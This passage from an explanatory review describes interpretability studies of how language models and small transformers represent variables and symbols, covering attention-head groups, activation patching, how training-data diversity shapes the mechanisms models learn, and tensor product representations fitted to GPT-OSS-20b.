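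They also compared the heads' outputs across prompts that used the same tokens in different roles. If a head's output encodes the variable, all prompts with an A at the relevant place should give similar outputs, whatever the token is. If it encodes the token, outputs should be similar only where the token is the same. The correlations with these two predictions were:

| Heads | Output encodes the variable | Output encodes the token |
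|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The symbol abstraction heads fit the first prediction better, but their outputs still contained some information about the token. To test whether the heads nevertheless represented the variable in the same way across different tokens, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell A from B using the heads' outputs, then tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. Its accuracy was 98.6% for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads.

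This result is evidence against unrelated entries such as *cats-as-subject*, because a classifier trained on some tokens could not then generalize to others. But it does not show that the model uses only the shared part of the code, or how the model attaches a token to a role.

The last check was ablation, which means disabling a component to see whether the model can do the task without it. For each of the three groups, the researchers disabled heads one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they disabled random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all the heads in the model to get the same drop. The groups are therefore necessary for the task, but they may not be specialised for it, because disabling heads required for reading examples of any kind would give the same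 result.

### Induction heads and function vectors

Symbolic induction and ordinary induction seem to be carried out by different heads. Yang and colleagues gave the model a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how strongly each head copied from the token that had followed the current token when it first appeared. The correlation between this measure and the symbolic induction score was only 0.13 in the first version of the paper and 0.11 in the revised version.

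The match with function vectors was much closer. A function vector summarizes a task by averaging the outputs of certain heads over many prompts that demonstrate it. Adding the vector to the residual stream can make a model do the task without examples. To find the heads that produce such vectors, the researchers scrambled the answers in the examples, replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. This recovery had a correlation with the symbolic induction score of 0.82 in the first version and 0.86 in the revised one.

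Yang and colleagues infer from the correlation that these are essentially the same heads and that function vectors can carry out symbolic computation. But function vectors can represent tasks that have no obvious variables, so the heads might be passing on a label for the task ("repeat the first item") rather than a variable within it.

The revised version also measured function vectors at the third item of each example, where their correlation with symbol abstraction heads was 0.47. The model may therefore work out the task separately for each example before combining the results. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) describes a similar two-step process in Google's small Gemma-2 2B.

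### Other models and other tasks

The published study covers 13 open-weight models. The nine from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families did the task almost perfectly when given 10 examples, and all nine had the three groups of heads in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had few or no symbol abstraction heads. Yang and colleagues take this as further evidence that the mechanism supports the ability, and suggest that it may appear only once the model or its training set exceeds a certain size.

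The GPT-2 models both support the hypothesis and pose a problem for it. They had few abstraction heads, yet some of their heads passed the test for symbolic induction, the second stage, which is supposed to work on variables that the first stage supplies. Either those few abstraction heads were enough, or a head can pass the test without receiving variables in the proposed way.

The researchers also tried two tasks that need more than copying. The first used letter strings, where the "successor" rule turns [i j k] into [i j l] and the "predecessor" rule turns [j k l] into [i k l]. Llama-3.1 70B solved 99.2% of the successor problems and 82.0% of the predecessor problems. The second used word pairs that were either synonyms ("lazy : idle") or antonyms ("energetic : idle"). The model chose the right word over the one the opposite relation would give in 77.0% of the synonym problems and 88.4%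 of the antonym problems. The same three stages appeared in both tasks. For letter strings, the model seemed to retrieve a letter first and then use the MLPs in later layers to move it forwards or backwards in the alphabet.

However, the individual heads often differed. The scores of symbolic induction heads for the ABA and ABB patterns had a correlation of 0.54, so many of the same heads handled both. For synonyms and antonyms the correlation was −0.63, so heads that scored high for one relation tended to score low for the other. A general mechanism for applying rules to variables might be expected to use the same heads for both relations, as a computer runs different programs on the same processor. The word-pair result looks more like separate circuits with the same layout.

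### What happens as examples accumulate

Small models need more examples to do the task well. Gemma 2-2B continued ABA patterns correctly 17% of the time after one example, 93% after four and 99% after ten. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) studied what the extra examples change inside Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B.

The three groups of heads could be detected after a single example. More examples mainly increased their influence, by up to eight times, without adding many new heads. In Gemma, at least four of the five strongest symbolic induction heads stayed the same each time the number of examples increased, and the same was true of the retrieval heads. *Latent Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports a similar strengthening in a different kind of task, where the model must infer an unstated intermediate concept.

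Wessel then saved the heads' outputs from prompts with ten examples and copied them into prompts with fewer. In Gemma, patching all three groups of heads raised accuracy on ABA from 17% to 88% with one example. With no examples, the prompt is just "ks ^ ixe ^", which has no right answer, so accuracy here means how often the model followed the pattern of the prompt that supplied the patch. Patching only seven symbolic induction heads and nine retrieval heads raised it from 1% to 56% for ABA and from 8% to 73% for ABB. Wessel left out the symbol abstraction heads in this test because a prompt without examples has no third item where they could work. Patching random heads had no such effect.

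These figures overstate how much of the effect comes from an abstract rule. The source prompts shared tokens with the prompts that received the patch, so retrieval heads could have carried the answer itself. Patching only the retrieval heads raised accuracy to 67% with one example and 18% with none. Wessel argues that if the patch simply carried the answer, accuracy would have reached the 99% that Gemma achieves with ten examples, but accuracy could also fall short of 99% if the patch transferred the answer incompletely.

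A stricter test patched only the symbolic induction heads, using source prompts with completely different tokens. For ABA, the results were:

| Model | Examples in prompt | No patch | Source with same tokens | Source with different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 0 | 1.0% | 31.0% | 23.0% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 1 | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0 | 2.5% | 35.5% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1 | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
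| Qwen 3-4B | 0 | 0.0% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 1 | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% |

In Llama, the effect was almost the same whether or not the tokens matched, as one would expect of a true variable. In Gemma and Qwen, part of the effect depended on the tokens.

Wessel also built a function vector for each pattern by averaging Gemma's outputs over many prompts with different tokens, which removes most of what is specific to any one token. Adding the ABA vector to prompts with no examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86%, while adding a random vector of the same size reduced it to zero. With the retrieval heads disabled, accuracy with the function vector was only 13%. The heads that produce the final token therefore seem to rely on a signal about the pattern that can be supplied from outside.

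Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25 to reach 86% accuracy. Without this amplification, accuracy was 2%. The experiment shows that the later heads can respond to a general signal for the pattern, but the model may not normally solve the task with that signal alone.

Wessel concludes that the mechanism for following these rules is present before the model is given any examples. In one sense this must be true, because examples in a prompt do not change a model's weights. The more informative finding is that the model uses the same heads to follow the rules whether the prompt contains one example or ten.

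### Variables, positions and approximate symbols

Yang and colleagues suggest that their findings may resolve the old dispute about symbols. On their account, Marcus was wrong that a network needs built-in machinery for variables, but Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that abstract reasoning requires symbols, since the network had to develop its own. They also take the results as evidence that language models do more than retrieve approximate matches from their training data.

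Yang and colleagues caution that the supposed variables carry some information about the tokens. In the first version of the paper, they wrote that the model more likely implements the three stages approximately than exactly, and suggested that this might explain content effects such as belief bias. The revised version leaves open whether the implementation is exact. An approximate mechanism would fit Smolensky's limitivism better than a strict implementation of a symbol system. But the token information does not rule out exact symbols, because a model could store a clean variable alongside other information and use only the variable. Wessel's results with different tokens suggest that whether the symbols are exact may vary between models.

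The task's simplicity is a more serious limitation. A is always the first item in a line and B is always the second, so "the next item is an A" and "copy the first item" always lead to the same token. Because there are only two patterns, marking a third item as an A conveys the same information as marking the whole example as ABA. The experiments could therefore have found a switch between two copying routines. Such a switch would ignore content and work for new tokens, so it would be more than a table of memorised cases, but it would not need variables that the model can use anywhere else. Wessel makes a related point by calling the task "essentially a 3-column table with a copy operation".

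One of Yang and colleagues' checks suggests that position matters. They used four-item patterns (AABA, ABCB and ABCC) to find out how symbolic induction heads locate the right item in earlier examples. The heads' queries and keys correlated more strongly with an item's position in the line (0.63 and 0.73) than with the variable before it (0.33 and 0.29). A more demanding test would put the same variable in different positions in different lines and check whether a patch still transferred it correctly.

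Even for this task, mechanisms other than the proposed one are possible. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found that small transformers trained on this task developed symbol abstraction heads but applied the pattern by rotating vectors, without the other two groups of heads. Random tokens may also favour symbolic methods. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) found that transformers developed symbolic strategies when the tokens had no fixed meaning, and that the strategies depended on the structure of the task. Ordinary words have fairly stable meanings, so a model that treats "ks" as a placeholder may handle "dog" differently.

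## Training small models to see when symbolic mechanisms appear

Researchers who download Llama-3.1 get only the finished network, so they can examine its attention heads but can't tell which training examples produced them or how the network did the task before it had them. To learn this, they train small transformers from scratch on data they generate themselves and save checkpoints during training. Wu and colleagues used this approach to watch a model learn to follow variables through short programs. Li and Webb used it to find out which kinds of training data lead a model to treat the ABA and ABB patterns as abstract rules.

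### Following a variable to its value

Dereferencing means finding the value a variable refers to, if necessary by way of other variables. The programs in Wu and colleagues' experiment looked like this, but were longer:

```
a=5
c=a
k=2
j=k
b=j
w=j
#w:
```

The last line is a query for the value of w. Since w=j, j=k and k=2, the answer is 2, reached in three steps, or "hops". The other lines are distractors. Two of them (a=5 and c=a) form a separate chain, while b=j branches off the correct one.

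The real programs had 16 assignments followed by a query, and required one to four hops. In early trials with fewer distractors or shorter chains, models learned to answer without following the variables. For instance, a model could do well by giving the number at the start of the longest chain. Wu and colleagues therefore made their program generator favour long chains when adding a line, so that a typical program contained several.

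The 37.8-million-parameter model went through three phases. For the first 800 training steps it learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% and stayed there until about step 14,000. During this second phase it relied on two shortcuts. It gave the number on line 1 or, if line 2 contained a number, it gave that one. The first shortcut would give 5 in the example above. It often worked in the real programs because long chains tend to begin near the top. In the third phase accuracy rose again, to above 99.9% by the end of training at step 105,400.

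Five more runs with different random seeds went through the same phases. Wu and colleagues also trained a model without 10% of the possible pairings of letters and digits, so it might never have seen k=2, for example. It did about as well as the original, so memorised pairings can't explain the result.

### Tracing the value from line to line

To see how the trained model found its answers, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the relevant chain, for example from k=2 to k=7. They then patched activations from the run on the changed program into the run on the original, one place at a time, to see where this changed the answer to 7.

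In most programs the value moved along the chain. In the example, it would start at the "2" in k=2, then reach the "k" in j=k, the "j" in w=j and finally the query. Most of this happened in the middle layers, and three heads in the last layer delivered the result. One head in layer 8 took part in both the second and the third hop, as one would expect if the model had learned a general instruction, usable at every step, to fetch whatever the variable on the right refers to. Separate routines for each chain length would be less likely to share a head. But the tracing was incomplete, because in four-hop programs the signal disappeared after the second line of the chain, although the model answered these programs correctly too.

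The model also kept its line-1 shortcut. When a chain of two or more hops began on line 1, the model moved the number directly from line 1 to the end of the program in an early layer. From the second phase until the end of training, patching the end of the program in layer 2 changed the model's answer in over 80% of programs with the answer on line 1. The line-2 shortcut faded. Wu and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism developed on top of the earlier shortcuts and overrides them only when they would give the wrong answer.

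A test set of 16-assignment programs hides this mixture because both methods work on it, but programs of other lengths reveal it. On programs of 2 to 25 lines, the model remained accurate when the answer was on line 2 or later. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. The model had a general method but was using a shortcut in those cases, so the failures alone might wrongly suggest that it could not follow variables.

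The model also handled chains of up to 13 hops, as long as the answer was not near the top. This is less impressive than it sounds, because if these programs had 16 assignments like the others, a 13-hop chain left room for only three distractors and therefore very few wrong numbers.

*In-Context Algebra* describes a similar mixture in a small transformer trained on equations whose symbols change meaning from one sequence to the next. The model first learned to copy answers from identical equations earlier in the text, and later learned to apply general rules, such as working out which symbol acts like the number 1 in multiplication. It kept the attention head that did the copying, and when the researchers planted an earlier equation with a wrong answer, that head promoted the wrong answer too.

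### Separating names from values

A model could pass all these tests with an unrelated vector for every pairing of a variable name and a digit, like the *cats-as-subject* entries described earlier. To test whether the model represents the name and digit separately, Wu and colleagues re-expressed the residual stream as 256 components, each a fixed combination of the original 512 numbers. They found 10 components that best predicted the digit and 26 that best predicted the name, and swapped only one of these groups between two programs. The answer changed as predicted in 92% of cases for the digit components and 87% for the name components. If each pairing had its own unrelated vector, no such swap could replace the digit without changing the name.

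Wu and colleagues had less success finding a complete record of the program. They used linear classifiers to try to read the current values of all 26 letters at the end of each line. In the best layer, the classifiers got 31% of the assigned variables right and recovered the whole record only 9% of the time. Wu and colleagues infer that the model tracks only the variables it needs. But when the model processes an assignment line, the query that names the needed variable hasn't appeared yet. It seems more likely that each line stores the value of its own variable and that the last line fetches the one it needs. A computer's addressable memory also keeps values in separate places rather than all in one.

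### Varying the training data

Li and Webb trained transformers the size of GPT-2 Small (12 layers, about 90 million parameters) on five-token versions of the ABA and ABB prompts, each with one complete example and one unfinished line. As in the larger models, symbol abstraction heads computed which rule the example followed at the third token.

Finding these heads in one model doesn't show how strongly another model relies on an abstract rule. For that comparison, Li and Webb used a measure called the flip rate:

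1. Average the activations at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and do the same for 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. Call the averages m(ABA) and m(ABB).
2. Give the model a new ABA prompt. At the third token, in every layer, replace the activation h with h − m(ABA) + m(ABB). For an ABB prompt, do the reverse.
3. Check whether the model now gives the answer that the opposite rule requires.

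The flip rate is the fraction of prompts on which adding the difference between the two averages flips the model's answer. Both averages come from the same tokens, so subtracting one from the other removes most information about particular tokens and leaves the difference between the rules. A high flip rate therefore means that the model represents the rule in a form that doesn't depend on the tokens, and that its answer depends on this representation. A low flip rate may mean that the model has no such representation, or that the representation is at another position or in a form that adding a fixed vector can't change.

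Li and Webb varied the training data in four ways:

| What varied | Least diverse data | Flip rate | Most diverse data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | near 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Tokens tied to one role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |

The first row adds little to what accuracy already shows, because models trained on few examples memorised them and failed on new prompts. The comparison between two rules and ten also changed the pattern length as well as the number of rules, since the ten patterns had five items (ABABA, ABCBA and so on) while ABA and ABB have three.

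The vocabulary result is more informative, and the number of possible examples may explain it. Only the first three tokens determine the rule. With 50 tokens there are 50 × 49 × 2 = 4,900 possible examples, and each would appear about 400 times in 2 million training prompts. A model could memorise each example's rule and then answer prompts it had never seen, since only the unfinished line would be new. With 500 tokens there are about 500,000 possible examples, which appear about four times each. With 10,000 tokens there are 200 million, and almost all of them never appear. The flip rate rises over the same range of vocabulary sizes in which memorising the examples becomes impractical.

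### Equal accuracy with different mechanisms

For the last row of the table, Li and Webb varied role-token bias, their term for the share of tokens that appear in only one role during training. At 100%, half the vocabulary appears only as A and the other half only as B. The model can then identify the rule from the third token alone, without comparing it with the first two, because an A-only token in that position must mean ABA.

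Accuracy on prompts like those in training stayed near the maximum at every level of bias, but the flip rate fell from 98% without bias to almost zero under full bias. Ordinary prompts would not have distinguished these two models, although the unbiased one had a rule that could be switched regardless of the tokens and the fully biased one apparently did not.

Li and Webb could detect part of this difference without looking inside the models by using reversed-role prompts, which put A-only tokens in the B role and B-only tokens in the A role. The rule stays the same, so a model that follows it should do just as well, while a model that relies on what it has learned about individual tokens will be misled. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, models trained without bias generalised well and models trained with full bias failed. With much larger vocabularies, models passed at every level of bias,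 even though they had never seen the restricted tokens in their new roles.

For the biased models, Li and Webb measured the flip rate on reversed-role prompts too, using averages from prompts with familiar roles. The near-zero rate therefore shows that any representation of the rule in these models did not carry over to new pairings, though they may still have had one that worked for familiar pairings.

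Writing a reversed-role prompt requires knowing which tokens were tied to which role. Li and Webb knew this because they had made the data. Even with that knowledge, the method has a blind spot. Models trained with 100 tokens, two rules and no bias had a flip rate of only 5% when they first reached 95% accuracy. They answered new prompts correctly, and there were no fixed roles to reverse. (The 98% in the table comes from a separate experiment with more training data, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.)

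There is also a mathematical reason why behaviour can't always reveal which mechanism a network uses. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that produce identical outputs from identical inputs, so no test that only sets inputs and reads outputs can distinguish them. They also trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s. All reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of units that carried the answer contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

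However, mechanisms can differ in size or location and still use the same method. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three small transformers on the same task and got almost unrelated weights. In each, a three-dimensional subspace of the activations was enough to do the task, and these subspaces encoded nearly the same information in different coordinates. Six pretrained language models likewise shared a single direction that controlled whether a verb was singular or plural. Li and Webb's small-vocabulary models are a clearer case of different mechanisms, because they also behaved differently once the roles were reversed.

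### Networks without attention

Transformers have several features that might help with symbols, so Li and Webb removed them one at a time. One variant had separate MLP weights for each position, another used the same vector as query, key and value, and a third replaced the usual comparison of queries and keys with a small learned network. With 10,000 tokens, the first two reached flip rates of 100% and the third reached about 90%.

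Li and Webb then trained a plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention and receives the whole prompt as one long vector. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. As in the transformer, the flip rate fell as bias increased, and accuracy on reversed-role prompts depended on vocabulary and bias in a similar way. The main difference was that the perceptron needed about 40,000 training steps to master the task, twice as many as the transformer. They conclude that data diversity matters more than network design. They found a similar pattern in a second task, which required linking people to their properties.

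The perceptron's flip rate is weaker evidence than the transformer's. In a transformer, the edit changes only the third token's vector. The perceptron has no separate vector for each token, so Li and Webb had to edit its entire internal state. That edit could change an instruction such as "output the fourth token" without changing anything that works like a variable. It is still unknown how the perceptron does the task.

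The success of Li and Webb's perceptron on reversed-role prompts is more telling, because it applied the rule to tokens in roles they had never played in training. But this doesn't clearly contradict Marcus's 1998 argument about networks of this general kind, because a network trained on Marcus's binary strings has nothing to teach it what to do with a final 1. Li and Webb's perceptron, however, represents each of 10,000 tokens with just 64 numbers, so the tokens' vectors must overlap, and what the network learns about one token in role B probably carries over to others.

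### When the mechanism appears

With small vocabularies, the flip rate rose sharply long after accuracy had levelled off, so the accuracy curve did not reveal the change. With a 50-token vocabulary, the flip rate was still 0% when the model first reached 95% accuracy, and it took about 6.5 times as many steps to rise.

A much smaller model, with two layers and about half a million parameters, took longer to learn the task, but by the time it had, its flip rate was already 96%. Li and Webb suggest that it didn't have the capacity for the statistical solution that the larger model found first. This complicates the idea, suggested by Yang and colleagues' results with GPT-2, that symbolic mechanisms appear once a model is large enough. More capacity may help with a hard task, but on an easy one with little variety it can also make a model more likely to memorise.

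Longer training does not always favour the general solution either. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes, in which the current item determines the probabilities of the next. With few processes, the model memorised them and used the prompt only to identify which one had produced the sequence. With many, it learned to estimate the probabilities from the prompt, which also works for unfamiliar processes. With an intermediate number, it learned the general method first and later drifted into memorising. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports a related effect in a different task. Even when the data were diverse enough for the general solution to last through 100,000 steps, models also kept moving closer to the memorising solution.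 The general methods in these two studies need not involve variables, but the results suggest that a mechanism found at one checkpoint may not still be in use at a later one.

### From small models to large ones

Large pretrained models do poorly on the kind of task Wu and colleagues' small model mastered. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (Jin, Deng and Wang, 2026) gave 13 open-weight models chains such as K = apple, B = K, D = B and asked for an immediate answer. The models reliably followed only 1.4 to 3.6 lines. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 292 billion parameters, followed 4.0.

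The researchers then added a small trainable component (a LoRA) at one layer of Qwen3-8B and left all the original weights unchanged. Training it on such chains raised accuracy at 24 lines from 15.5% to 99%. The component adjusts each token's vector separately and can't move information between lines, so the model's existing attention heads must do that. The model identified which chain each line belonged to by using information from the previous line in that chain. When the researchers blocked attention between consecutive lines of a chain, accuracy fell to chance.

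This resembles how values moved in Wu and colleagues' model, but the mechanism is different. In Qwen3-8B, the lines pass on the identity of the chain, while the word "apple" stays in place until a late layer copies it. Jin and colleagues argue that most of the mechanism had already formed during pretraining. They repeated the procedure on checkpoints of OLMo, another open model. With the added component, OLMo could follow 10.2 lines after 84 billion tokens of pretraining and 23.7 lines after 336 billion, while without it the model never reached two. Because the component was trained on this task, the results show that the weights can support a long chain, but not that the model follows one when it reads ordinary text.

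In another case, a result from small models didn't carry over to pretrained models. Earlier work had found that small models trained to track a series of rearrangements combined the changes step by step through their layers. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar process in pretrained models, using stories about boxes. A typical story lists what is in seven boxes, adds instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with "Box 1 contains the".

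CodeLlama-13B didn't update its record of the boxes' contents as the story went on. At the last word, classifiers could tell with almost 90% accuracy whether an object was in the box in question, but they located objects across all the boxes less than 30% of the time. The model seemed to collect the relevant facts in parallel once it had identified the relevant box. When an object was removed from a box, the model marked it with a signal that suppressed its name in general, not just for that box, which led to predictable mistakes. Tang and colleagues suspect that step-by-step tracking is less necessary when the text names every object outright.

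In their own models, Li and Webb reproduced only the first of the three stages found in large language models, and they caution that training on mixed data, followed by further tuning, may produce different dynamics. Their figure of 500 tokens therefore can't serve as a threshold for commercial models. But they did show that a model can be highly accurate while relying on a mechanism tied to familiar pairings, which are common in ordinary language. For example, many sentences describe mice eating cheese, but very few describe cheese eating anything. A large model might rely on association for such words and on a general rule elsewhere, just as Wu and colleagues' model combined a general method with a shortcut. Someone testing a closed model can reverse the obvious pairings, and a failure would be informative. A pass would be weak evidence about the less obvious pairings, which outsiders can't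 find without the training data.

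## Replacing a model's internal states with a symbolic formula

Yang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Li and Webb each edited part of a model's activations and left the rest unchanged. McCoy and colleagues replaced the activations altogether. Their method, DISCOVER, calculates substitute vectors from a formula that contains only fillers and roles, then puts them into the network in place of the original activations. If the network still gives the right answers, the formula has captured everything in the activations that the task requires.

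The formula is the tensor product representation, which Smolensky proposed in the late 1980s to let networks hold symbolic structures. He wrote in 1990 that the networks of the time did not seem powerful enough to learn representations of language by themselves. McCoy, Tal Linzen, Ewan Dunbar and Smolensky introduced DISCOVER in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018), which studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. The 2026 study extends DISCOVER to large language models.

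### A sentence as a grid of numbers

The earlier example gave *cats* the vector [1, 3] and *dogs* the vector [4, 1], and adding them lost the word order. A tensor product representation gives the roles vectors as well, say [2, 1] for the subject and [1, 1] for the object. (Both sentences have the same verb, so this example leaves it out.) The tensor product multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector and arranges the results in a grid. Adding the grids gives the representation of the sentence:

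```
cats as subject     dogs as object     cats chase dogs
     2  1                4  4                6  5
     6  3        +       1  1        =       7  4
```

The first grid contains 1 × 2 and 1 × 1 in its top row, and 3 × 2 and 3 × 1 in its bottom row. "Dogs chase cats" gives a different total, with 9 and 5 in the top row and 5 and 4 in the bottom row, so the total preserves word order.

Getting a filler back out is called unbinding. To find the subject, take a vector whose product with the subject's vector is 1 and whose product with the object's vector is 0. Here that vector is [1, −1], since 2 − 1 = 1 and 1 − 1 = 0. Multiplying each row of the total by it gives 6 − 5 = 1 and 7 − 4 = 3, which is [1, 3], the vector for *cats*. The corresponding vector for the object is [−1, 2], and it gives [4, 1], or *dogs*. In general, if u is the unbinding vector for role j, then

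(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) u = Σ fᵢ (rᵢ · u) = fⱼ,

where fᵢ is a filler's vector, rᵢ is the vector of its role and ⊗ is the tensor product. This works exactly as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Otherwise it may still work approximately.

The activations of a real network are lists rather than grids, and their length may not match. McCoy and colleagues therefore use the formula

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

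where the matrix W converts the grid into a list of the right length and b is a vector that stays the same for every input. For GPT-OSS-20b they used 100 numbers per filler and 50 per role, which makes a grid of 5,000 numbers, while the model's own vectors have 2,880. W can also rotate and stretch the whole set of vectors. This changes every number but need not disturb the underlying arrangement, much as converting heights from metres to feet changes the figures but not who is taller. It is one reason why nobody could spot such a structure by looking at the raw activations.

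### Fitting the formula to a network

McCoy and colleagues explain the procedure with a small recurrent network that had learned to reverse lists of up to six letters. The first half of the network, the encoder, turns a list such as Q M Z into a single vector of 64 numbers. The second half, the decoder, writes Z M Q using only that vector. The test has three steps:

1. Guess which fillers and roles the vector contains. The fillers are presumably the letters, but there are several plausible sets of roles, called role schemes.
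2. Find the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b that bring the formula's output as close as possible to the encoder's vectors for 50,000 training lists.
3. For new lists, give the decoder the formula's output instead of the encoder's, and count how often it writes the whole answer correctly.

The second step uses only the encoder's vectors, so the researchers do not adjust the formula to make the decoder's answers come out right. They compared five role schemes, which describe the list Q M Z C as follows:

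| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right-to-left | fourth from end | third from end | second from end | last |
| Bidirectional | first, and fourth from end | second, and third from end | third, and second from end | fourth, and last |
| Neighbours | between start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and end |
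| Bag-of-words | present | present | present | present |

The bag-of-words scheme represents the null hypothesis that the vector records which letters are in the list but not their order. It gives every letter the same role, so the formula produces the same vector for Q M Z and Z M Q, and no decoder can reverse both lists correctly. If this scheme had worked as well as the others, the test would have provided no evidence of structure.

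The bidirectional scheme gave at least 99.98% accuracy in each of ten copies of the reversal network, and right-to-left roles did nearly as well. Left-to-right roles fit poorly, which makes sense because a network that writes the last letter first mainly needs each letter's distance from the end.

McCoy and colleagues then repeated the test on four kinds of network, including transformers and plain multilayer perceptrons, which they had trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists. With bidirectional roles, average accuracy was above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and 97.3% in the other. Bag-of-words failed in all twelve. It worked much better on networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant. So the method can also detect when a network makes little use of order.

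A good fit is not automatic, because the formula is restrictive. With left-to-right roles, for example, the vector for Q M Z minus the vector for Q S plus the vector for V S must equal the vector for V M Z, and most ways of assigning vectors to lists would break that rule. Extra parameters alone don't explain the successes either. The neighbour scheme has 729 roles and the bidirectional scheme only 21, yet the neighbour scheme did worse every time. (Whether a sufficiently flexible fit could find structure in anything is a separate question.)

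### Full stops in seven language models

A language model computes a vector for each token in each layer, not one for the whole sentence. Each token's vector can draw on all earlier tokens, so the full stop is the first place where a model could store the entire sentence. McCoy and colleagues tested whether seven open-weight models, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b, do this. They trained a separate decoder, a small transformer, to reconstruct the preceding text from the full stop's vector alone.

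The decoders perfectly reconstructed every simple sentence, such as "The spy helped the poet". They were typically more than 85% accurate on lists of three to five nouns. On complex sentences with clauses, adjectives and passives, they usually reproduced over half word for word.

The researchers then fitted the formula to the full-stop vectors and gave its output to the same decoders. For simple sentences, a scheme with three roles (subject, verb and object) gave perfect accuracy. For lists, bidirectional roles did about as well as the real vectors. For complex sentences, bidirectional roles did clearly better than roles based on grammar, even when the decoder had to write out the sentence's grammatical structure. The full-stop vector therefore seems to encode mainly word order, and the decoder can work out the grammar from that.

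Because the decoder was new, this part of the study shows only that the information is present in a form the formula can imitate. The language model might not use it.

### Six tasks in GPT-OSS-20b

To close the gap, McCoy and colleagues fed the formula's output into a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b. They used six tasks: arithmetic (7 + −6 × 3), choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises, predicting the output of a short Python program, and three kinds of sentence rewriting (into the passive, into the present tense and into a question). The model's own accuracy was 76% on the logic task, 94% on passives and above 96% on the rest.

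The researchers replaced the vectors of every token that varied from problem to problem, in all 25 layers, and left only the fixed instructions and worked examples unchanged. The model then wrote its answer from the substituted vectors. Fitting and testing the formulas took more than 3,000 hours of GPU time, so the researchers studied only one model this way.

The best role scheme assumed that each token's vector contains that token and all earlier ones. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for *poet* would contain *spy* in the role "subject noun, as recorded at the object noun". With such roles, accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the model's own on every task, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector contains only its own token did worse, so the model seems to combine several role-filler pairs in one vector. But on the three language tasks, roles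 based only on word order came almost as close to the model's accuracy as roles based on grammar.

The formula describes only how the model encodes a problem. For 7 + −6 × 3, it adds up one contribution from each token and has no term for the product of −6 and 3, so the network must still do the multiplication when it generates the answer. The result supports the claim that GPT-OSS-20b's inputs have symbolic structure, but it doesn't show that the steps from input to answer follow symbolic rules.

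### Editing one part of a representation

If a sentence's vector really is a sum of role-filler pairs, then subtracting one pair and adding another should turn it into the vector for a different sentence. In the example with two-number vectors, subtracting the grid for *cats* as subject and adding the one for *dogs* as subject (8 and 4 above 2 and 1) gives

```
6  5       2  1       8  4       12  8
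7  4   −   6  3   +   2  1   =    3  2
```

Unbinding the subject now gives 12 − 8 = 4 and 3 − 2 = 1, which is *dogs*. The object is still *dogs*, so the sentence has become "dogs chase dogs". Soulos and three colleagues introduced this kind of edit in 2020 and called it constituent surgery. It calculates the change from the formula, whereas activation patching copies numbers from another run of the model.

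McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS-20b, with 100 trials of each, and the average success rate was 90.3%. In one kind, the model had to put a sentence such as "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. The researchers subtracted *polite* in the role of object adjective and added it in the role of subject adjective. If the edit works, the model writes "The polite economists stop the tourists", even though *polite* described the tourists in the sentence it received. Edits of this kind succeeded 98% of the time.

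The edit might only have moved *polite* to an earlier place in a numbered row of words. To check this, the researchers compared two sentences:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

In both sentences, moving *popular* to *librarian* shifts the adjective from fifth place to eighth. The grammatical change differs, because the librarian is the object in the first sentence and part of the phrase "behind the librarian" in the second. If the model stored only word order, an edit calculated for one sentence should also work on the other. With phrases like "behind the librarian", edits from the other sentence succeeded at most 7% of the time, while edits calculated for the sentence itself succeeded at least 94% of the time. With relative clauses ("who advises the ambassador"), edits from the other sentence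 succeeded up to 61% of the time. The roles the model represents therefore depend on grammar, but some seem to be mixed with word order.

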